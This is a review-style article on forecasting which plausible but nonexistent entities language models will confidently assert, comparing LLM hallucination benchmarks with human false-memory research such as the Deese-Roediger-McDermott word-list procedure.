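# Predicting which plausible nonexistent entities language models will confidently assert

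## What counts as asserting something that does not exist?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text on almost any subject, but some of it is false. Some of these falsehoods concern things that do not exist, such as a scientific paper nobody wrote, a disease no doctor has described, or a software package nobody released. Researchers usually call these errors "hallucinations", a term that also covers wrong dates, bad sums and misread documents. Most of the invented items resemble real ones, which makes them hard for readers to catch but also suggests that they might be predictable, much as psychologists can predict which words people will wrongly remember from a list.

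Models make these errors in two ways. One is *acceptance*, in which the user supplies a false name and the model treats it as real. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, assembled more than 60,000 names of things that do not exist and asked models about them. Google's open model Gemma 3 described one of these, a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human", as though it were real. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma 3 placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and added that it is also known as the "North Tarrytown train disaster".

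In the other kind of case, *production*, the model supplies the name itself. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published papers and asked models to supply its title, authors, journal, year and identifier. More than half of the replies gave a title that matched no paper in any of four bibliographic indexes.

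Acceptance and production need different measurements. In an acceptance test the researcher writes the list of names, so the only thing left to judge is whether the reply treats the item as real. Jung and Gonen's hallucination rate does just that:

hallucination rate = replies that do not abstain ÷ questions asked

In a production test, the names to check come from the model's answer, so someone has to extract them and look each one up. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) include both kinds of test in one benchmark, *HALOGEN*. They check every package that a model imports in a piece of code against the Python Package Index, and every title it cites against the search engine Semantic Scholar. But when they ask about a meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died before Nietzsche was born, they check only whether the model answers as if the meeting happened.

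Production rates also depend heavily on whether the denominator includes responses in which the model declined to answer. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated a reference in 10.2% of all its responses, the lowest rate of the 26 models, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. It fabricated a reference in 21.3% of the responses where it did answer.

### How a model comes to write a name

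A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of "DEEPSEEK", which may reach a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of many steps. In the notation of Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, for a question x and an answer y made of tokens y₁ to y_T:

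p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The software usually chooses each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At low temperatures, the software nearly always chooses the most probable token. It generates names the same way as any other string of tokens, and no separate step checks whether a name refers to anything.

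The probabilities come from training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides into two main stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples and adjust its weights, the strengths of the connections inside the network, so that it gives more probability to the text that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on examples of the behaviour they want and rewarding replies that people prefer or, in fields such as mathematics and code, that pass a check. Many recent models also learn at this stage to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Real pipelines are more complicated. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, lists a midtraining stage and a long-context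 stage between pretraining and the three steps of post-training.

A model's *parametric memory* is what it can recall from its weights alone. A product such as ChatGPT puts the model in a larger system, often with web search. A search for an invented conference returns nothing, and Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with search often abstained as a result. They add that search helps less with rare things that do return a few matches, and that privacy or cost rules it out in some settings. Topaz and colleagues also tested their models without search. Such tests measure parametric memory and probably overstate the errors that users of a chatbot with search would see.

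*Abstention* is the right response to an invented name, though its edges are blurred. Jung and Gonen count five kinds of reply as abstaining:

- the model expresses doubt or ignorance
- it treats the name as a typing error and describes something similar
- it asks for more context
- it breaks the name into parts and guesses at a meaning
- it declines to give the detail requested while taking the thing's existence for granted

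The last kind is hard to classify. A reply that an invented concept "has no particular date of origin" avoids inventing a date but still treats the concept as real, so a model with a low hallucination rate may still accept some invented concepts. Abstaining replies can also contain false claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 of them and found that 17.2% included something false or nonexistent about a related subject. Agnimo and colleagues similarly argue that the score on another test with invented entities records failures to abstain but does not identify the fabricated statements.

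### Invented things and false claims about real things

A *fabrication* is a statement that treats a nonexistent entity as real. Most definitions of hallucination are broader. Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, which includes a wrong birthday for a real person. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines it as output that does not agree with the training data or with the text the user supplied. Under this definition, a model whose training data stops in September 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, when it says the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. It does hallucinate when it describes "Storyhouse", a Hong Kong bookstore that Bang and colleagues made up.

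The two definitions usually agree about invented entities, but they can differ when an invented name appears in the training data. Ravichander and colleagues searched training corpora for false package names that models had written and often found them word for word. A model that repeats such a name is faithful to its training data by Bang and colleagues' test, but the name still counts as a fabrication because the package does not exist.

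Errors about real things should be counted separately. When the models in the study by Topaz and colleagues named a real paper with a working identifier, they listed its authors correctly only 51.7% of the time. In the incorrect lists, they typically kept the true first author and made up the rest. One model gave the exact title of a published study of fat tissue around the heart with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) also separates the question of whether a real source supports the claim that cites it from the more basic question of whether the source exists.

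Some cases are borderline. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. DeepSeek's answer was "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. This could be classed as a wrong fact about a real thing, since Kalai and his dissertation both exist, but the title names a document that nobody wrote. The simplest rule is to count an item as nonexistent if its name has no referent, even if it mentions real people or places. Topaz and colleagues in effect follow this rule when they class a reference as fabricated because no indexed paper has its title.

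Nobody can prove that a name has no referent. Jung and Gonen accept a name as nonexistent if it has no exact match in Dolma, a text collection of more than two trillion tokens, and they concede that a few of the names they accept may belong to real things, especially recent ones. Topaz and colleagues face the same difficulty with papers that no index lists. In both studies, "nonexistent" means that a thorough search found nothing. That is good enough for estimating rates over thousands of items, but a claim about one particular name needs another check.

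### What makes an invented name plausible

Plausible items are well formed and close to real items. Random strings of letters are neither, so they would fool few people and reveal little about how models go wrong. Jung and Gonen create plausible items by recombining real names. For technical terms, they swap or splice words, so that "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry", with pieces of "enteric" and "macromolecule". For events, creative works and places, they join a common pattern ("Methods in") to a rarer phrase from the same category ("Intelligent Human"). This method is better at keeping items close to real ones than at making them well formed. For example, "Hama Battle of Fort" consists entirely of pieces of real names but is not well formed.

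To check the results, two fluent English speakers rated a small sample on a five-point scale. Invented terms averaged 3.89 for plausibility and rare real terms 3.50. For events and other named entities, the invented ones averaged 3.71 and the real ones 4.29. Neither difference was statistically significant. The raters also found the invented entities vaguer than real ones, and that difference was significant. These ratings deserve only modest weight, since the two raters agreed barely more than chance on the plausibility of terms. People evidently do not share a fixed sense of what sounds real, so predicting errors from plausibility will require a more reliable measure than raters' judgments.

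### Three meanings of "confident"

Writers on this subject often call models confident, and they mean at least three different things by it.

*Assertive wording* means that the user sees a flat statement, with no "perhaps" or "I am not certain". Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) measure it in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* by having a second model score text from 0 to 1 for decisiveness. On short texts, those scores closely track human ratings. *High output probability* means that the model gave large probabilities to the tokens it wrote. *Agreement across samples* means that the model gives answers with the same meaning when asked the same question many times.

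A model can show one of these three kinds of confidence without the others. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three tries it gave three different dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, each without hedging. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 models rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the probabilities the models gave to their chosen answers. Across individual questions, the correlation averaged only 0.135. A self-rating is not quite the same as assertive wording, and none of the tasks involved invented entities, but the correlation is too weak to treat one kind of confidence as a stand-in for another.

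Measures that draw on a model's internal state also give different results from one another. Gani and colleagues scored the reasoning model QwQ-32B on a set of very hard exam questions, and it got 11% right. Its wording scored 0.55 for decisiveness. A measure from token probabilities gave 0.61, agreement across samples gave 0.70, and a measure that also used the network's hidden activity gave 0.82. The scales are not strictly comparable, since the token measure needed rescaling to fit between 0 and 1, but a reader could form quite different impressions of the same text depending on the measure.

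None of the three implies that an answer is true. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) collects wrong answers that had high probability and stayed the same across samples, even though the model could answer correctly under other conditions. *HACK* (2025) reports more such errors when the temperature drops from 1 to 0.5. Lower temperatures make samples more alike, so a claim that a model "always gives the same answer" means little without the temperature setting.

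A reply is a confident assertion if it presents the nonexistent item as real without effective hedging, whatever the model's underlying probabilities. The definition depends on the reply's wording because that is what matters to a person who acts on a fabrication.

### What a forecast would be

A forecast of fabrication is a probability, set before the model runs, that a given model will assert a given item in response to a given prompt. It estimates the sum of p(y | x), from the formula above, over every answer y in which the model treats the item as real. This sum can be close to 1 even when each answer is very improbable. For example, a model might name different founders and host cities for the conference "Methods in Intelligent Human" on every run, but treat the conference as real every time.

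A forecast has to include the prompt, which can change the result greatly. With little reasoning allowed, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B accepted about 5% of Jung and Gonen's invented entities when asked whether the entity existed, and about 80% when asked where it was or took place. The second form is a *presupposing question*, one that assumes the entity exists. The probability also has to be fixed before the model answers, so methods that read token probabilities as the answer appears or compare several finished answers don't count as prediction, though they may detect a fabrication.

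Forecasts can have three levels of detail. The coarsest predicts *how many* errors a model will make. For example, Kalai and colleagues forecast that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, but their calculation doesn't identify which ones. A finer forecast predicts *where* errors will be more common, such as in legal terms than in festivals, or under one form of question than another. The finest predicts *which* items the model will assert, for example that it will accept "levamisole dermatitis" but reject "urodynamic carotid stenosis", both invented terms from Jung and Gonen's list.

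Success at one level does not carry over to the next, since a forecaster could correctly predict that a passage will lead a model to invent a paper and still have no idea of its title. Fifty of the passages that Topaz and colleagues used had already been published with a fabricated reference. When models fabricated a reference for these passages, it was generally a different one, and their output as a whole bore little resemblance to the published fabrications. Predicting acceptance is easier at this finest level, because the forecaster starts with a list of names and only has to assign a probability to each. To predict production, the forecaster must also come up with the name, out of all the names a model could write.

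## How do people come to remember words they never saw?

Psychologists worked on a version of this forecasting problem long before language models existed. People who study a list of related words often remember a word that was not on it, and some lists produce this error more than fifty times as often as others. Recall tests resemble production, because people write down the words they remember and any false word comes from them. In a recognition test, which is closer to acceptance, the experimenter supplies a word and asks whether it was on the list.

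### The "sleep" list

In 1894, E. A. Kirkpatrick reported that students who heard "spool", "thimble" and "knife" often recalled "thread", "needle" and "fork" too. In 1959, James Deese measured this error using 36 lists, each containing the 12 words most closely linked to one missing word. People tried to recall each list right after hearing it. They recalled "needle" 42% of the time when it was the missing word, but nobody recalled "butterfly" when it was. Deese was more interested in how associations affect recall in general, and other psychologists paid the errors little attention for decades.

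Roediger and McDermott revived the method in *Creating False Memories* (1995). They began with the six lists that had produced the most errors for Deese, and their participants recalled the missing words 40% of the time. They then expanded the set to 24 lists. Psychologists now call the method the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (*DRM*) procedure and the missing word the *lure*.

The best-known list has 15 words, including "bed", "tired", "dream", "snore" and "nap". Participants hear the words one at a time and are then asked to write down, in any order, every word they are sure they heard. Even so, 61% write "sleep", which is not on the list. On average, they recall the words that are on the list at the same rate. In a later recognition test, 80% identify "sleep" as a word they heard.

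The DRM procedure produces false memories without a story to embellish, a misleading question or a long delay, though many memory researchers had assumed that at least one of these was necessary. The false memories can also be detailed. When a man and a woman take turns reading the lists, participants often say which of them spoke the lure.

### Which lists work

Researchers build all the lists in much the same way, but some produce false memories far more often than others. *Norms for word lists that create false memories* (Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, 1999) reports results for 36 lists. At least 60% of people falsely recalled each of the words "window", "sleep", "smell" and "doctor", but only 20% falsely recalled "fruit" and 10% "king".

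Deese had already found the best predictor of these differences. It comes from free association, a task in which people see a word and give the first other word that comes to mind. *Backward associative strength* is the average probability that a word on the list will bring the lure to mind:

backward strength = (1/n) × Σ p(lure | list word i)

For example, 73% of people answer "sleep" when they see "nap", and 64% do so when they see "bed", but nobody does when they see "peace". The average over the "sleep" list is 0.431. *Forward associative strength* runs in the opposite direction:

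forward strength = (1/n) × Σ p(list word i | lure)

Forward and backward association strength can differ greatly for the same pair of words. In the published norms, 19% of people who saw "sleep" answered "dream", but nobody answered "nap". Across Deese's 36 lists, backward strength had a correlation of 0.87 with false recall.

A larger analysis in 2001 covered 55 lists of 15 words, with false recall ranging from 1% to 65%. The researchers entered seven possible predictors into one regression equation. Three were the lure's length, frequency in print and concreteness. The other four described the list: backward strength, forward strength, the number of associations among the listed words, and the share of those words that people correctly recalled.

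Only backward strength and correct recall clearly helped predict false recall independently of the other predictors. False recall had a correlation of +0.73 with backward strength and −0.43 with correct recall, so people made fewer errors on lists they remembered well. People also falsely recalled longer lures less often, with a correlation of −0.37, but length added nothing once the other predictors were accounted for. All seven predictors together explained about 68% of the variation in false recall between lists.

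A few of the lists show what the two useful predictors can and cannot do.

| Lure | Backward strength | List words recalled | False recall of lure |
|---|---|---|---|
| sleep | 0.431 | 61% | 61% |
| king | 0.230 | 65% | 10% |
| shirt | 0.186 | 64% | 27% |
| window | 0.184 | 63% | 65% |
| sweet | 0.172 | 63% | 54% |
| butterfly | 0.045 | 70% | 1% |
| rubber | 0.033 | 53% | 32% |
| bitter | 0.011 | 68% | 1% |

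"Sweet" and "bitter" are both tastes, and their lists share several words, but the words on the "sweet" list bring their lure to mind far more strongly. The words on the "rubber" and "butterfly" lists both bring their lures to mind only weakly, but people remember the "butterfly" list much better, which may help them notice that "butterfly" was not on it.

Other cases are harder to explain. "King" has the seventh-highest backward strength of the 55 lists, yet only 10% of people recall it. "Window" and "shirt" are almost identical on both predictors, but people falsely recall "window" more than twice as often.

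### How much can any predictor explain?

No predictor can account for random variation in the data. To estimate how much was random, the researchers split the data in half and compared the lists' false-recall rates in the two halves. The rates correlated at 0.90, and the researchers took the square of that, 81%, as the most variation any predictors could explain. Their equation explained 68%, or 84% of that maximum.

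This ceiling is probably too low. The 81% measures how well one noisy half of the data predicts the other noisy half. A predictor without noise could do better, up to 90% or slightly more by standard test theory. The equation would then have explained about three-quarters of what was explainable, which is still a lot for a psychological experiment.

The 68% also measures how well the model fits known results rather than how well it would predict new ones. The researchers set the weights using the same 55 lists, and the usual correction for having seven predictors lowers the figure to about 63%. A bigger problem is that correct recall comes from the same tests as the errors, so nobody knows it before testing people on the list. Backward strength is known in advance, and alone it accounts for about 53% of the variation (0.73 squared).

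False recognition was harder to predict. The same seven predictors explained 48% of its variation, and its correlation with backward strength was only 0.43. Participants had already taken a recall test on each list, which may have affected their recognition answers.

### Why people mistake a thought for a memory

Backward strength suggests how the lure comes to mind, but not why people believe they heard it. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye addressed that question in 1981 with their work on reality monitoring, or telling memories of real events from memories of one's own thoughts. In 1993, Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out a broader theory of *source monitoring*, in which people judge where a memory came from by its qualities. Memories of outside events tend to include more sights and sounds, and memories of thoughts more traces of the thinking that produced them.

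The activation/monitoring account of the DRM procedure combines this theory with word association. As people hear "bed", "nap" and "snore", each word activates the idea of "sleep", whether or not they notice. At the test, "sleep" comes to mind easily, and they have to decide whether they heard it or only thought of it. They often decide wrongly.

Several findings support the activation step. Some participants report silently rehearsing the lure while they listened. Hearing a list also makes people more likely to complete a word fragment with its lure, even when they are not asked to remember anything. Studies of older adults and people with Alzheimer's disease support the monitoring step. Their word associations remain largely intact while their source monitoring declines. They recall fewer of the studied words than younger adults but falsely recall lures at least as often.

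The negative correlation with correct recall also fits the account. People who remember the studied words in detail have more to compare the lure with. If recalling list words only helped bring the lure to mind, the correlation should have been positive.

Making the studied words more distinctive usually helps people reject words they never saw. Slower presentation and repeated study often reduce false recall, and people who study pictures falsely recognize fewer items than people who study words alone. But some conditions that make people think harder about meaning increase both correct and false recall.

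People warned about the effect before studying the lists can watch for the lure, but they still make the error. A warning given only at the test makes little difference. In 2001, Jason Hicks and Richard Marsh even found that false recognition rose when they asked people to judge whether each word had come from the experimenter or from their own minds.

People falsely recognise fewer unstudied words when they see a list than when they hear it, at least when the test is also visual. In one experiment, 40 university students heard some lists and saw others on a screen. After correction for guessing, they falsely recognised 44% of lures from the lists they heard and 32% from those they saw. The experiment included ordinary DRM lists and lists of members of a category, whose lures seldom come to mind during study. Seeing the words reduced false recognition equally for both types, so people were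 probably rejecting lures at the test rather than noticing them during study. The advantage disappeared in a second experiment, where the test concerned the meaning of the lists. This suggests that seeing the words had not simply weakened people's understanding of what each list was about.

A wrong answer can still have more than one cause. Parks, Yonelinas and Wahlheim (2026), in *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes*, propose three processes:

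- *false recollection*, in which a person seems to remember details of meeting the lure
- *false familiarity*, in which the lure merely feels familiar enough to accept
- *recollection rejection*, in which a person remembers something that rules the lure out

Researchers have estimated false recollection, recollection rejection and familiarity from confidence ratings, using a model in which false recollection produces "old" responses of the highest confidence and familiarity produces responses across the scale. They plot how often people accept lures against how often they accept unrelated new words, starting with only the most confident acceptances and then adding less confident ones. They estimate false recollection from the left end of the curve, recollection rejection from the right end, and familiarity from the bend. People could accept two lures equally often but differ in how often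 they accept each with full confidence, so predicting how often people make errors does not necessarily predict how often they make confident ones.

### Association or gist?

Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed a different explanation, *fuzzy-trace theory*, in which people store two separate records of an experience. Verbatim traces preserve the surface details of particular words, while gist traces preserve meaning. "Sleep" fits the gist of its list, so people who rely on gist tend to accept it. People who retrieve verbatim traces can reject it, but these fade faster than gist traces.

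One objection in the 2001 analysis was that nobody had measured gist independently for these lists. Saying that "sweet" attracts errors because its list has a strong gist explains nothing if the errors are the only evidence of that gist. Backward strength could serve as the measure, but then the two theories would make nearly the same predictions.

Chang, Brainerd and colleagues (2025), in *How gist and association affect false memory*, supplied the missing measure of gist strength. They asked 150 students to rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly the words on each of the 55 lists were related in meaning, without showing them the lures. The average ratings ran from 2.04 to 6.54 and were highly reliable. The "sweet" list scored 5.55 and the "bitter" list 3.75. Gist strength correlated with backward strength at 0.49, so the two overlap only partly. For instance, the "army" and "black" lists have almost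 equal backward strength, but their gist ratings are 6.53 and 3.39.

The team also gave recognition tests to 530 students who had not taken a recall test first. Taken separately, gist and backward strength predicted false recognition about equally well, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.53. When both were entered into one equation with the other predictors, only gist remained statistically significant. For immediate false recall, only backward strength remained significant.

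Backward strength had a large effect on false recognition when gist was weak but little effect when gist was strong. Chang and colleagues suggest that gist and word associations compete for attention. When a list has an obvious theme, people may think about how the words fit together instead of following each word's separate associations. The study did not test that explanation directly.

Free association and recall both require people to come up with a word, so backward strength may have an advantage in predicting recall whatever the true mechanism, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. It is clearer that the best predictor depends on the test. If language models behave similarly, the features that predict which names they produce may differ from those that predict which names they accept.

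### The dispute over forward strength

Forward associative strength, the strength of associations from the lure to the list words, can also help distinguish the theories. If studied words activate the lure, only associations from the list to the lure should matter, whereas if errors come from shared meaning, both directions should matter, because an association in either direction can indicate that two words have features in common.

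In the 2001 analysis, forward strength had almost no correlation with false recall (0.08). Brainerd and Ron Wright argued in 2005 that this result meant little because researchers had built every list from words that the lure brings to mind, so forward strength varied too little to show much correlation. Brainerd and Wright's own study found an effect of forward strength.

Beato and Arndt (2021), in *Questioning the Role of Forward Associative Strength in False Memories*, tried to answer the objection by varying forward strength widely. They built 28 six-word lists, each with three lures, and paired the lists by theme. One list in each pair had strong forward associations and the other had weak ones, while average backward strength was similar. Forty participants falsely recognised 20.1% of lures from the strong lists and 18.6% from the weak ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

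Forward strength was almost uncorrelated with false recognition (−0.03 across lists and 0.05 across individual lures), while backward strength correlated at 0.64 and 0.66. Nobody falsely recognised "Excedrin", a brand of painkiller, although it had the highest forward strength of any lure, while 70% of people falsely recognised "thief", which had the highest backward strength.

This addresses the complaint about restricted range, but it does not settle whether forward strength has an effect. With only 28 lists, the experiment had about a 35% chance of detecting a medium-sized correlation at the list level, although analyzing the 84 lures individually raised that to 80%. Some earlier studies, including two by Arndt, found an effect of forward strength. Backward strength is clearly the safer predictor. Any effect of forward strength is probably smaller or depends on conditions that nobody has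 yet identified.

### False memories of words that do not exist

People who falsely remember "sleep" are remembering a real word and are wrong only about whether it was on the list. Invented names, however, refer to nothing that exists. The closest human parallel comes from *False memories from nowhere* (2025), in which Gatti, Petilli and colleagues ran the procedure with pseudowords, which are pronounceable letter strings with no established meaning.

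They first generated more than 65,000 pseudowords that followed the spelling patterns of Italian. To estimate what each might suggest to a reader, they used fastText, a program that represents words as lists of numbers, or vectors, based on the contexts in which they appear. It also learns vectors for short strings of letters, so it can build one for a word that was not in its training data. For an English-like pseudoword such as "boppies", it averages the vectors for pieces such as "boppi" and "oppie". Pseudowords with similar vectors should suggest similar meanings.

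From these the team made 15 lists of 12 pseudowords and showed them to 63 Italian speakers. After each list, participants spent two minutes on another task and then judged 12 items, four old and eight new. The new items varied in their distance from the average of the list's vectors. Participants falsely recognised 20% of the items nearest this average and 9% of those farthest away, with a fairly steady decline in between. They correctly recognised 80% of the studied items.

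Spelling explained much of this. Gatti and colleagues compared statistical models using the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards accuracy and penalises extra predictors. Adding similarity of spelling improved the score by 22.3 points, and adding similarity of meaning improved it by another 6. A difference of more than 2 generally counts as substantial evidence, so the effect of meaning is credible but modest. Together, the two kinds of similarity explained only about 5% of the variation in individual responses. They show where errors become more common but would not reliably predict one person's answer to one item.

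The measures also don't fully separate spelling from meaning, because FastText builds its vectors for pseudowords entirely from letter strings. Part of the apparent effect of meaning may therefore come from spelling patterns that the spelling measure didn't capture.

Gatti and colleagues argue that the result counts against the activation account, at least in its usual form. A pseudoword has no place in a person's network of known words, so studying a list cannot activate it there. They prefer *global matching* models, in which people compare each test item with everything they studied and accept it if the overall similarity is high enough. In these models, the error arises during the test rather than during study. Supporters of the activation account could reply that the network also includes parts of words, and Gatti and colleagues themselves say it would need to. The experiment tested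 only recognition, so it doesn't show how people might produce a false pseudoword unprompted.

### Predicting the exact word

Most older models of memory predict how many errors people will make, but not which words they will wrongly remember. These models represent words as random vectors, so "nap" is no closer to "sleep" than to "carpet". Newer models use vectors learned from large collections of text, so words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors.

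Ham and Jenkins (2023), in *A Computational Model of Lexical False Memory based on Semantic Distance*, treat each studied word as a source of activation that spreads to nearby words and fades with distance. The activation of a test word x is the sum over all studied words xᵢ:

activation(x) = Σ exp(−k × distance(x, xᵢ)²)

A small value of k lets activation spread widely, so a lure near many studied words can end up more active than the studied words. The model then adds random noise to the activation, and the person responds "old" if the total passes a threshold.

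Ham and Jenkins tested the model on 107 people. It reproduced the general pattern, with more false recognition of lures than of unrelated words, but it underestimated errors on lures and overestimated errors on other words. They suspect the fitting procedure caused this, because the model can produce a strong effect with other settings. Another possible weakness is that distance in the model is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent that "nap" brings "sleep" to mind much more often than "sleep" brings "nap" to mind.

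Guitard, Saint-Aubin and colleagues (2025), in *An embedded computational framework of memory*, go further and have their model name the word it recalls. They gave it a vocabulary of 41,005 words and applied it to tests in which people recall a short list in order. The model works in four steps:

1. It stores each studied word with its position in the list, but copies only some of the information. In the main simulations with word meanings, it copies each feature of the first word with a probability of 0.265, and later words less well.
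2. To recall a word, it uses the position as a cue. This retrieves a blend of the stored words, in which those from the closest-matching positions count most.
3. It compares the blend with every word in its vocabulary.
4. It reports the most similar word if the similarity passes a threshold, and otherwise reports nothing.

False recall happens when the blend resembles an unstudied word more than any studied one. In a demonstration with the lure "bass", the blend grew more similar to "bass" as the number of related words on the list rose from zero to three to six. When Guitard and colleagues replaced the learned vectors with random ones, the similarity stayed near zero regardless of how many related words were on the list.

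They compared the model with people's recall in six experiments of 100 young adults each, using items related by meaning, sound or spelling. The model reproduced the general patterns of correct and false recall, including errors on words that the experimenters had not chosen as lures. This is a harder test than the standard DRM procedure, in which researchers choose the false word to look for in advance. However, the team generally chose vectors to suit each experiment and adjusted how well the model stored the words, which made a good fit easier to achieve. Later simulations combined meaning, sound and spelling.

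The model can recall only items already in its vocabulary. For the experiments with three-letter non-words, Guitard and colleagues could list all 17,576 possible letter combinations, but nobody could list every paper title or personal name someone might invent.

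## Do language models show the same false-memory effect?

Several teams have given the DRM lists to language models. The models usually accept far fewer lures than people do, and some accept none. But in these tests the list stays in the prompt, where the model can reread it, whereas a model judging an invented name from parametric memory has no list to check.

### Word lists in the prompt

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models through the Lens of Cognitive Psychology*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 eight lists of 15 words and had it label 48 words as old or new. These were 24 words from the lists, the eight lures, and 16 words connected with four lists the model had not seen. GPT-4.1 recognised every studied word, even when it had to solve arithmetic problems before the test. It also labelled 11.4% of the lures as old, or about one per test.

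For comparison, Cao and colleagues report that the model accepted 5.3% of unstudied words, but that group seems to include the lures. If it does, GPT-4.1 accepted only about 2% of the other 16 words. Being related to a list therefore made an error more likely, as it does in people, but the effect was much smaller. Two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, rejected every lure. (The "8B" means that the model has about eight billion weights.)

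De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, tested six open models. They put 12 lists in one message and then asked about 168 words, one at a time, in the same conversation. They used 30 versions of the prompt because small changes in wording can alter a model's answers. They left out step-by-step reasoning because the test gives people little time to deliberate. People accept about 70% of the lures from these lists.

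| Test | Model | Lures accepted | Unrelated words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | about 2% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% |
| | Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% |
| de Langis and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| | Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| | Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| | Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |

Gemma 2 9B shows the clearest effect. Qwen2 7B accepted more lures, but it accepted unrelated words just as often, so association doesn't explain its errors. In all three families, the larger model rejected nearly every lure. But size can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4.1 scored higher than the two small models on Cao and colleagues' other memory tests, yet it was the only one of the three to accept any lures. Familiarity with the test may also matter. Psychologists have reprinted these lists for decades,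 so the models' training data probably included them, along with explanations of the trick.

The low error rates make sense if the prompt works as an exact record. De Langis and colleagues also asked their models to repeat strings of up to 50 digits, and all six did so almost perfectly, while people can repeat about seven.

That record becomes less dependable as the conversation gets longer. In another experiment by Cao and colleagues, GPT-4.1 studied 980 pairings of made-up objects with made-up locations, then judged those pairs along with 980 new combinations of the same objects and locations. It kept recognising nearly all the studied pairs, but it accepted 12.7% of new combinations early in the test and 64.9% near the end.

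The model also mistook new combinations for studied ones more often when their parts had appeared in many studied pairs. The error rate was 16.9% for parts that had appeared once and 52.5% for parts that had appeared 20 times. The second figure needs caution because it is unclear where the new combinations came from. The 20 objects and 20 locations at that level make only 400 pairs, and the model had studied 400 pairs. However, the increase began at three appearances, where this problem does not arise.

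This experiment is closer to the problem of invented entities than the DRM lists are, because Jung and Gonen build their invented names the same way, from familiar parts in new combinations. The result also fits the global-matching models that Gatti and colleagues prefer for pseudowords, in which every extra appearance of a part makes all combinations containing it seem more familiar. A standard spreading-activation model predicts that the studied pairs would become harder to recognise, but they did not.

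### When similarity is the only evidence

A vector database stores each item as a vector and retrieves items solely by how similar their vectors are to the query's. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) used a program called BGE-large to turn the words of 24 published DRM lists into vectors. They counted a word as "remembered" if it was similar enough to its list, and set the threshold just high enough to exclude every unrelated word. At that threshold, the system accepted 14 of the 24 lures (58.3%), close to the human rate of about 55%.

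The same team offers a mathematical explanation in *The Price of Meaning* (Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a memory represents each item x by a vector φ(x) and gives it a score f(x) = w · φ(x), where w is a vector of length 1 that stands for the query. The memory accepts x if the score reaches a threshold τ. Now take a lure c that lies within a distance δ of some weighted average of the studied items x₁ to xₖ:

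‖φ(c) − Σ aᵢφ(xᵢ)‖ ≤ δ, where every aᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ aᵢ = 1

If every studied item clears the threshold by a margin of at least m, so that f(xᵢ) ≥ τ + m, then:

f(c) ≥ τ + m − δ

The memory must therefore accept the lure whenever δ is smaller than m. Because the score is linear, the score of a weighted average is the weighted average of the scores, which is at least τ + m. Moving a distance δ away from that point can lower the score by at most δ.

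For example, suppose "bed", "nap" and "snore" score 0.80, 0.90 and 0.85, and the threshold is 0.70, so the smallest margin is 0.10. If "sleep" lies within 0.04 of the plain average of the three vectors, its score is at least 0.85 − 0.04 = 0.81, and the memory accepts it. Any threshold high enough to exclude "sleep" would also exclude "bed". If "sleep" were 0.20 from the average instead, its score could be as low as 0.65, and the memory might reject it.

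The theorem is sound, but the data do not match Ray Barman and colleagues' account of how it applies. They report that δ was smaller than m for all 24 lures. The vector database should then have accepted all 24, but it accepted only 14. The theorem's conditions therefore cannot all have held at the threshold they used. Some of the studied words may have fallen below that threshold too.

They also tested other kinds of memory:

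- A *graph memory*, which links items with similar vectors, accepted 20.8% of lures.
- A keyword search, which matches exact words, accepted none, but its results agreed with a search by meaning for only 15.5% of queries.
- A language model, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted none when it had the list in its prompt.

The graph memory's result provides little evidence about graphs, because the team scored its words by their similarity to the list, as they did for the vector database. They used a different program to make the vectors and a different threshold. The gap between 58.3% and 20.8% suggests that the close match with human error rates depends on the choice of program.

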